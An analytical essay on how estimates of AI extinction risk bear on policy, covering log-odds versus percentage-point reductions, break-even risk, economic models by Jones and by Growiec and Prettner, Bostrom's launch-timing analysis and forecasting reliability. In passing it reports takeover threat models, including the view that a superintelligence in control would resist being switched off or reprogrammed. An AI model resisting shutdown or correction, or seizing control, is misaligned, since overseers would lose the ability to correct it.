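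A ban on one dangerous use of AI might make a fixed cut, if everyone thinks that use adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whatever they think about the rest. A safeguard that prevents a certain share of disasters, such as half, makes a proportional cut. On the log-odds curve, a policy reduces the risk most when the risk is near 50%. Similarly, ten extra marks on an exam greatly change the chance of passing for a student near the pass mark, but hardly change it for a student who is almost certain to pass or fail.

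The same pattern follows from the formula. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives

new risk = p × e^(−k) / (1 − p + p × e^(−k)).

When k is small, e^(−k) is about 1 − k. The risk then falls by k × p × (1 − p) / (1 − kp), and since kp is also small,

risk reduction ≈ k × p × (1 − p).

The product p × (1 − p) is 0.09 whether the risk is 10% or 90%, so a small effort with a k of 0.1 would lower either risk by about 0.9 percentage points. At a risk of 50%, the product is 0.25, and the same effort would lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points.

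The match between 10% and 90% no longer holds for larger efforts. The table compares an effort that removes 5 percentage points of risk, one that halves the risk, and one that halves the odds.

| Starting risk | Reduction from a 5-point cut | Reduction from halving the risk | Reduction from halving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 (all of it) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
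| 90% | 5.0 | 45.0 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 5.0 | 49.5 | 1.0 |

Halving the odds of extinction lowers the risk by more percentage points at 90% than at 10%, because it moves a 90% risk towards 50%, where further effort reduces the risk more, and moves a 10% risk further from 50%.

Halving the risk and halving the odds have nearly the same effect when the risk is low, but very different effects when it is high. Someone who puts the risk at 99% would expect halving the risk to lower it by 49.5 points and halving the odds to lower it by about 1 point. In Jones's model of safety spending, a given amount of spending cuts the risk by the same proportion whatever its level, so a higher risk always justifies a larger budget. If effort instead shifts the log odds, the benefit of halving the odds is largest at a risk of about 59% and then declines. Someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 95% would then have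 less reason to fund the effort, since its benefit falls from 16.7 points to 4.5.

The claim that the level of risk is a distraction does not always hold, because under two of the three curves people need to know the starting risk to calculate the reduction.

### The logistic success curve

The log-odds measure entered this debate through Yudkowsky's essays. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a character called Amber has invested in a company that is building trading drones and whose chief executive does not take security seriously. Amber thinks advice would still be worthwhile, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, replies that advice would not raise the chance that much. The odds against the project are perhaps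 1,000,000 to 1, and good advice might make success five times as likely, which would bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

Coral says that a project with a 15% chance of success would be on a better part of the curve, and that it could make sense to look for ways to raise that chance to 30% or 80%. Multiplying the project's odds by the same factor of five would raise its chance to about 47%. That gain of 32 percentage points is some 80,000 times the gain for Amber's company. Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they cannot save.

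Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same curve in "Death with Dignity", an essay he posted on April Fools' Day. He despairs of humanity's chances but urges people to keep trying, and he measures their progress in log odds of survival. Doubling a tiny chance counts as one unit of progress, even if the chance still rounds to zero. In the thread about p(doom), a commenter called Orthonormal suggested that the essay had helped start the fashion for quoting such numbers. Yudkowsky answered that it was about "fighting for changes in log-odds" and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it.

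An example shows why someone might prefer to measure progress in log odds. Suppose that the chance of survival is 0.1% and that ten projects would each double the odds of survival. Together they raise the chance to just over 50%. The first project to finish adds a tenth of a percentage point, and the last adds almost 17 points. Measured in percentage points, the last looks nearly 170 times as valuable as the first, although all ten contributed equally and the order was accidental. Measured in log odds, all ten count equally. But if the other nine projects never happen, the first adds only a tenth of a point, so its value depends on what other people do.

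### Problems of unknown difficulty

The logistic curve is an assumption about how effort turns into success. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) derives a related curve from uncertainty about how hard a problem is. In his model, people solve a problem once they have spent D resources on it, and get no benefit before then. Nobody knows D, the problem's difficulty, in advance. The return to a little more effort is therefore the chance that it will be enough to solve the problem.

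Cotton-Barratt had in mind one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people cannot even guess the right power of ten. As a rough test, no range from X to 10X should contain D with a probability of more than 30%. With so little knowledge, he suggests treating each doubling of D within the plausible range as equally likely. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, then before anyone starts work,

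chance of success by the time people have spent z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and the chance that one more unit of resources brings success is 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, so each dollar achieves less as the total grows. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* made the same correction to an estimate that divided the AI safety community's whole effect by the number of people in it. If 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting disaster, 500 probably have much more than half that chance, so one extra researcher adds less than the average.

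To apply the model to AI, suppose that humanity goes extinct unless it makes AI safe before a deadline, and that people will put in 100 units of effort by then. If D, the effort needed, lies between 10 and 1,000 units, the risk is 50%, and doubling the effort lowers it by 15 percentage points. If D lies between 1 and 10,000 units, the risk is still 50%, but doubling the effort lowers it by only 7.5 points. If D lies between 50 and 5,000 units, the risk is 85%, and doubling the effort lowers it by 15 points, as in the first case. In this model, the width of the range determines how much extra effort reduces the risk, so the same risk can go with a large or small reduction.

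*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses the model to criticise a common argument for joining a cause. The argument is that the world is not quite on track to solve a problem, a strong extra push would solve it, and so the full value of a solution depends on the push. Suppose the best guess for D is 150 units and the push would raise total effort from 100 to 200. Someone who treats the guess as certain will think the push raises the chance of success from 0% to 100%. But if D could be anything from 15 to 1,500, the push raises the chance only from about 41% to 56%. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own effort probably won't decide the matter while recognising that a small chance of deciding it can still be worth the work.

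If effort is measured in doublings, each of the three response curves corresponds to a different belief about D. Cotton-Barratt assigns an equal chance to every doubling, which gives a fixed cut in points. He also considers a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on the difficulty and gives a proportional cut. The log-odds curve follows from a log-logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt chose equal chances because they are easier to calculate with, but he expects that people's real beliefs usually have a single smooth peak on that scale. The log-odds curve may therefore describe such beliefs better over the whole range, especially at the extremes, where extra effort matters least.

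All of this assumes that nobody knows much about the problem. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the Covid-19 vaccine as a counterexample. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have created an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum would pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Some problems may also be impossible to solve. In a follow-up to his first article, Cotton-Barratt splits the return to effort into three factors: the chance of eventual success, how many doublings of effort it might take, and whether success is plausible near the present level of effort. The commenter who wants a permanent halt would put the chance of eventual success at zero for research on controlling superintelligence.

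### From 10% to 1% and from 99% to 90%

The choice of measure can also cause mistakes when comparing two reductions. For example, in the comments on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony wrote that lowering the risk from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would increase the expected value of the future tenfold. If that were so, it would not matter much where the risk started.

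| Measure | From 10% to 1% | From 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 9 points | 9 points |
| Chance of survival | rises by a factor of 1.1 | rises by a factor of 10 |
| Risk of extinction | falls by a factor of 10 | falls by a factor of 1.1 |
| Odds of extinction | fall by a factor of 11 | fall by a factor of 11 |

The tenfold increase occurs only in the second case. If survival has a value of V and extinction a value of zero, the expected value of the future rises from 0.90V to 0.99V in the first case and from 0.01V to 0.10V in the second. Both reductions add 0.09V, so harsimony was right that they are equally good. Either would justify giving up as much as 9% of the value at stake. If a given amount of effort shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, the two reductions would also take the same effort, since both divide the odds of extinction by 11.

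Percentage points are the right measure for deciding whether a policy is worth its cost, because the expected benefit is proportional to them. Ratios can mislead. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it, but raising it from 80% to 81% does ten times as much good. Proportional cuts are convenient for describing how reliable a safeguard is, as when engineers say that an alarm prevents half of the deaths it is meant to prevent. Log odds are useful for comparing progress when people disagree about the overall danger. An optimist and a pessimist may agree that a research result halves the odds of disaster, even though one expects it to reduce the risk by 5 percentage points and the other by 1.

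Log odds are a poor guide to choosing between plans. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 20% chance of survival. Another depends on an uncertain technique and is equally likely to leave the chance at 1% or 45%, so it averages 23%. The second plan is better by 3 percentage points, but someone maximising the average log odds of survival would choose the first, because the 1% case pulls the second plan's average down to the log odds of an 8% chance. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) considers log odds as a scale on which each step down in risk would be worth the same spending, but admits that it makes no good case for minimising the log odds of extinction. Under the expected-value rule, each percentage point of risk reduction is already worth the same spending.

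### Estimating a reduction

Risk reductions are harder to estimate than the risk itself, which is the main difficulty with relying on them. A reduction compares two courses of events, and at most one of them will happen. Medical researchers can give a treatment to some patients and not to others, but as NunoSempere (2026) writes in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different safety strategy in each. The post's rough estimate for AI safety work ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduced. The top of that range is nearly 700 times the bottom, while extinction probabilities of 5% and 50% differ by a factor of ten. The estimate also counts only the work's benefits, although the safety community may have increased the danger by drawing attention to how powerful AI could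 become.

Estimating a reduction usually requires estimating the risk both with and without the policy. Suppose an analyst puts the risk at 25% with the policy and 30% without it, and each figure could be wrong by 10 points in either direction. The policy might then lower the risk by as much as 25 points or raise it by as much as 15. The uncertainty about the reduction is smaller if the same mistake affects both figures. An analyst who is too gloomy about AI companies may overstate both risks by 10 points, but the difference between them would still be right. An estimate of the reduction is therefore more reliable when both figures come from one person than when each comes from a different person.

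Some studies estimate both the probability of a catastrophe and how much policy would reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. The catastrophes it covered are much smaller than extinction, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10% of causing such a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They judged that practical measures and sensible regulation would lower the worst risks, but that several would still be at 10% or more.

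*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* describes a similar exercise by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on risks from AI. About 20 experts and professional forecasters estimated the chances of developments such as AI improving itself, both if governments or companies had taken a particular step and if they had not. The difference between the two forecasts is not necessarily the effect of the step, as the earlier example of a useless pause showed.

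Researchers can sometimes ask about a reduction in risk with a single question. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been *because* humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The answer is roughly the risk that enough research would remove, though Bensinger did not specify how much research would be enough.

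## The case that the size of the risk decides whether to build

If nobody builds superintelligence, it cannot kill anyone, so a ban that everyone obeys removes the whole risk of building it. Someone who puts that risk at 5% should expect the ban to reduce it by 5 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 50% should expect a reduction of 50 points. The size of the risk therefore matters a great deal to the choice of whether to build superintelligence at all.

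Suppose two more advisers, Elena and Farid, put the risk of extinction from building superintelligence at 10% and 50%. Both expect a safety programme to lower that risk by 5 percentage points. If companies are certain to build superintelligence, as Jones's model of safety spending assumes, Elena and Farid have the same reason to pay for the programme. But if governments can still prevent it from being built, the remaining risk also matters, which is 5% for Elena and 45% for Farid. If the benefits could justify a risk of up to 20%, Elena should want to build superintelligence and Farid should not.

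### Break-even risk

The most risk that the benefits can justify is the break-even risk. Let N be the value of the future if people do not build advanced AI, and A its value if they build it and survive. Extinction has a value of zero. If building carries a risk p, its expected value is (1 − p) × A, which is more than N only if p is below

break-even risk = 1 − N / A.

The earlier rule for safety policies gives the same answer. A ban reduces the risk by p, the value at stake is A, and the ban gives up a benefit of A − N. The ban is worthwhile when p × A is greater than A − N, that is, when p is above the break-even risk.

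The break-even risk is 20% if success would make the future a quarter more valuable, 50% if it would double the future's value, and 90% if it would multiply that value by ten. So two people who agree about the benefits but put the risk at 5% and 50% will disagree about building only if they think success would make the future between about 1.05 and 2 times as valuable. Neither should want to build if they expect a smaller benefit, and both should if they expect a larger one.

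The p in this comparison is the risk *if people build AI*, with whatever safety effort they would make. A forecast can be much lower, because it also counts the chance that nobody builds it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the forecast into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people
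- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start
- p₄, that if its goals start out right, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong

The forecast is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Growiec and Prettner give two illustrations with almost identical forecasts. If all four probabilities are 50%, the forecast is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three are 30%, 30% and 50%, it is 20%. But once AI arrives, the risk is 37.5% in the first case and 19.5% in the second. If the break-even risk is 25%, someone who accepts the first set of numbers should not build AI and someone who accepts the second should, even though their p(doom) is nearly the same.

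### What people with different numbers recommend

In a 2025 debate on the podcast *Doom Debates*, the physicist Max Tegmark put p(doom) at over 90%, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put it at under 0.1%. Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for banning superintelligence, and Ball opposed a ban. The gap between their estimates is enough to explain their disagreement. Even if they agreed about the benefits, they would reach the same decision only if they thought success would multiply the value of the future by more than ten, or raise it by less than about 0.1%.

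Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes their proposal as a worldwide ban, enforced by governments, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They think developers have to get its goals right on the first critical try, because once such a system is in control, it will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. They consider failure almost certain. If the risk is 95%, success would have to make the future 20 times as valuable to justify building, and if the risk is 99%, 100 times. Someone can therefore accept their case for a halt and still think superintelligence could greatly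 benefit people.

Others reject much smaller risks. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has called a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover unacceptable. A takeover might leave people alive, so his figure is not quite a probability of extinction. Still, some heads of AI companies have given a p(doom) in the same range and carried on building.

The table compares positions on building. The figures for everyone except Tegmark and Ball come from a list that Growiec and Prettner reproduce, and the people on it do not all define doom in the same way. The "2025 call" is a statement in which the Future of Life Institute asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

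| Person | Stated p(doom) | Position on building |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | Wants a worldwide ban with no end date |
| Max Tegmark | over 90% | Backs the 2025 call |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | Signed the 2025 call |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | Signed the 2025 call |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Builds advanced AI while trying to make it safer |
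| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–20% | Builds advanced AI |
| Dean Ball | under 0.1% | Opposes a ban |

Estimates of the risk predict the policy a person supports only when they are very high or very low. Bengio, Hinton and Tegmark support the same call with estimates from 20% to over 90%, while Bengio and Amodei give similar probabilities and act very differently. Those two may have different break-even risks, or the head of a company may expect rivals to build AI anyway, in which case the company's own restraint would remove much less than the whole risk.

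### How much risk faster growth can justify

Economists have tried to estimate the break-even risk from what advanced AI might be worth to people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple case in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with average US growth of about 2% a year over 150 years. In this case, each year of using the AI also brings a 1% chance of extinction, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

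They should continue for another year as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so the multiple is about six. The risk then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the growth is worth 10%. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop once it is worth ten years of consumption.

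How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, however rich the person becomes.

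If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people with a γ of 1 should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk would be 33%. With a γ of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With a γ of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, nobody should start, even with a γ of 1, because the risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption a year and the growth is worth only 10%.

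Jones then considers a single decision with a single risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. If they build AI, everyone may die at once, but otherwise consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI might also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years. The break-even risks are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
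|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for a γ of 2 shows why higher consumption alone justifies so little risk. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth, so the largest risk worth taking is 1 − 325/342, the 4.9% in the table. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, because people without AI already get 93% of the value that consumption can give them. Longer lives raise that limit to 467, since people have more years in which to enjoy what they have.

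For people with a γ of 2 or 3, the answer depends heavily on what AI does for health. If AI only makes them richer, a 5% risk is slightly too high. If it also doubles their lifespans, they should accept a 5% risk but refuse a 50% risk.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the break-even risk. With a γ of 2, infinite consumption and almost no discounting, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI does extend lives, it rises from 30% to 91%. The increase depends on adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, so someone who adds up well-being this way, without discounting, would accept a risk of up to 50% for that doubling.

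The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is much worse, and a model that reflected that view would give lower break-even risks.

It also matters whose risk aversion counts. Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they have more reason to gamble on growth. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles.

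### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation and find much smaller acceptable risks. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that could either raise growth to as much as 40% a year or, if the AI has the wrong goals, kill everyone immediately. The middle column of the table gives their break-even risks for 30% growth when people discount the future by 3% a year. The last column comes from a separate calculation, not from their paper.

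| Risk aversion (γ) | Break-even risk, Growiec and Prettner | Same model with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the paper's table lists it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

The smallest figures depend on an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and they treat life at that minimum as no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. If γ is 2, people are already within 0.002% of the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. The last column uses Jones's value for a year of life and keeps the other assumptions.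 The break-even risk still falls as γ rises, but people with a γ of 1.5 or 2 should now accept a 5% risk and refuse a 50% one.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after years of rapid growth. With a γ of 1.5 and the same growth and discounting, a planner acting for humanity would accept such an AI if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With a γ of 1, 42 years would be enough. These results show how strongly a 3% discount rate favours the near future. Someone who cares equally about people in every century would reject it in both cases.

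### Longer lives and Bostrom's 97%

In Jones's model, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, unless γ is close to 1. Longer lives are also central to the argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive now. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

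His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

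(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with N equal to 40 years and A equal to 1,400.

The result is very sensitive to how much people gain and how they value distant years. The values in the table come from Bostrom's formulas and his death-rate figures.

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| People live another 1,400 years, and every year counts equally | 97% |
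| People live another 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| People live another 1,400 years, but discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and each year of life is twice as good | 72% |

If people discount future years, most of the 1,400 years count for little, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should then no longer want to launch. The 97% figure holds only if people care as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

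### Choosing when to build

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer. Someone who calls a 10% risk unacceptable may mean only that people could reduce it by waiting. Jones's paper mentions this possibility but does not model it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include a pause. Corrected code from 2025 shows that a delay is sometimes best.

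Bostrom treats waiting as a balance between two ways of dying. If the launch date is later, researchers have more time to lower the risk, but more people die of ordinary causes before it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe, p, falls at a yearly rate r as safety work continues. Another moment of waiting increases life expectancy as long as

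r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how fast the launch is becoming safer. On the right, m₀ × (1 − p) is the rate at which people die who would otherwise have reached the launch and survived it. The small m₁ appears because people also get to live through the time they spend waiting. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

risk at the best launch date = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects only how long people must wait until the risk is low enough. The table shows the result for several rates of safety progress. A 10% fall means that the remaining risk shrinks by a tenth each year.

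| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | none | none |
| 10% | 19% or less | none | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% or less | 8 months | 1.7 years |

If the risk halves every year, someone who puts the initial risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both launch when it reaches 3.4%. The person who starts at 50% waits about three years longer. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, both should launch immediately, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement. They disagree most at rates in between. If it falls by 10% a year, the person who starts at 5% should launch immediately and the person who starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. Two people who agree on the initial risk can also disagree about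 when to launch if they expect safety to improve at different speeds.

Discounting makes longer waits worthwhile in this model, because it shrinks the benefit of centuries of extra life. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 1% a year, people should launch only once the risk is below 37%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting about 29 years. A large improvement in the quality of life can shorten the wait, since impatient people want to enjoy it sooner.

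Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers make moderate progress until AGI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months because they can study the real system. Fast progress continues for about another year, until the easy problems run out. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years after AGI becomes possible but before releasing it widely. It can even be best to speed up research now to reach that productive period sooner and then pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

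The plan changes again if researchers can test how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models a system whose initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test it each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. Such tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they usually expose a very dangerous system. The best policy is then to launch quickly after repeated passes and delay longer after failures. People with different initial estimates could agree on this rule in advance, provided that whoever controls the launch will obey it.

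These models leave out some ways a real pause could go wrong. Bostrom suggests that it might come too early to help, push development into military or secret projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He therefore says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Future people, unequal benefits and consent

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make their well-being central to debates about extinction. Häggström also worries that policymakers will treat the paper's calculations as advice, while Bostrom can deny having recommended anything.

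Even a limited concern for future people can greatly lower the break-even risk. Suppose that the survival of humanity is worth F additional life-years for each person now alive, and that F is the same with or without superintelligence. The break-even risk is then

1 − (40 + F) / (1,400 + F).

The break-even risk is 97% if F is zero and 10% if F is 12,200, which corresponds to about 150 future generations, each as large as the present one and living for 80 years. It would be higher if superintelligence also improved the lives of those generations or protected them from other dangers. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely.

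A critic in an online discussion of the paper proposed a milder change, in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for existing people is about 9 years away, when the risk is 32%, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. By Bostrom's formula, if they accept a tenth less, they can wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%, halving the chance of extinction for a fairly small loss to themselves.

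Bostrom replied to such criticism that he does not think only existing people matter. He wanted to find out what follows from one part of a plausible moral view, and had examined the interests of future people in other papers. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Other commenters answered that governments still care somewhat about the future, as policies on nuclear waste and climate change show, and that almost nobody is indifferent to human extinction.

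Critics also questioned the assumption behind the 97% figure that everyone would get the extra years. If only one person in a hundred could expect 1,400 more years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years and the break-even risk would be 25%. One commenter imagined killing 97% of people with certainty so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, although most people would think it monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, since some people would survive to have descendants.

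In response, Bostrom said that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance. His paper does discuss how the best date differs between people. An earlier launch is better for those who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour a somewhat earlier date.

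Several critics objected that people might live longer without superintelligence, because anti-ageing medicine could come from ordinary research or less powerful AI. Bostrom accepts that this would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, for example, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he treats such a breakthrough as a separate case and does not estimate its probability, and anyone choosing a launch date would need that estimate.

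Finally, Häggström thinks that, if asked, few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also want their children to live on after them. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply covers only relatives who are already alive.

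Häggström thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss this condition. Someone who accepts it could put the risk at 5%, believe that the benefits would justify a much higher risk, and still oppose building superintelligence until most people had agreed.

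## The case for precaution without a reliable probability

Break-even risks and launch dates are useful only to someone who can estimate how dangerous it is to build superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can do this well enough. They don't object to academic forecasting, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a better justification than a forecaster's guess. If they are right, governments should not rely on either the 5% or the 50% estimate and need some other way to choose a policy.

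### Why extinction forecasts are hard to justify

A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a tested theory or a good track record. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Using a different class might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for insurance. For extinction from AI, people have suggested extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution or accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

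Asteroids, like AI, have never caused human extinction, but scientists have a theory they can use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

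A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to how well they estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If e is the second forecaster's minimum (here 0.01), the two methods differ on only a share e of events, and usually by little. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, the first forecaster's average advantage is proportional to e². Luck affects the scores far more, so it takes about 1/e⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, to be confident of seeing the difference. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about 1/e⁶, or a trillion.

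The test would be easier if both forecasters answered the same questions, because luck would affect them alike. A separate calculation suggests that roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, still far more than one person is likely to answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and because forecasters graded by the logarithmic score face an unlimited penalty if they call something impossible and it happens. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But if nobody can check an estimate of 5%, the danger could be much smaller or much larger.

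### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid restricting AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Its "no regret" measures include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), adds measures such as screening synthetic biology orders and testing the cyberdefences of hospitals and power grids.

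People with opposed views of AI can accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three co-writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world. The article supports independent audits and more openness from AI companies, and opposes giving current AI systems control over nuclear weapons or government decisions. However, the measures it supports do not include a limit on how capable companies may make their systems. A policy can help at every level of risk and still be much too weak. For example, if the shared measures removed a fifth of a 50% risk, a 40% risk would remain.

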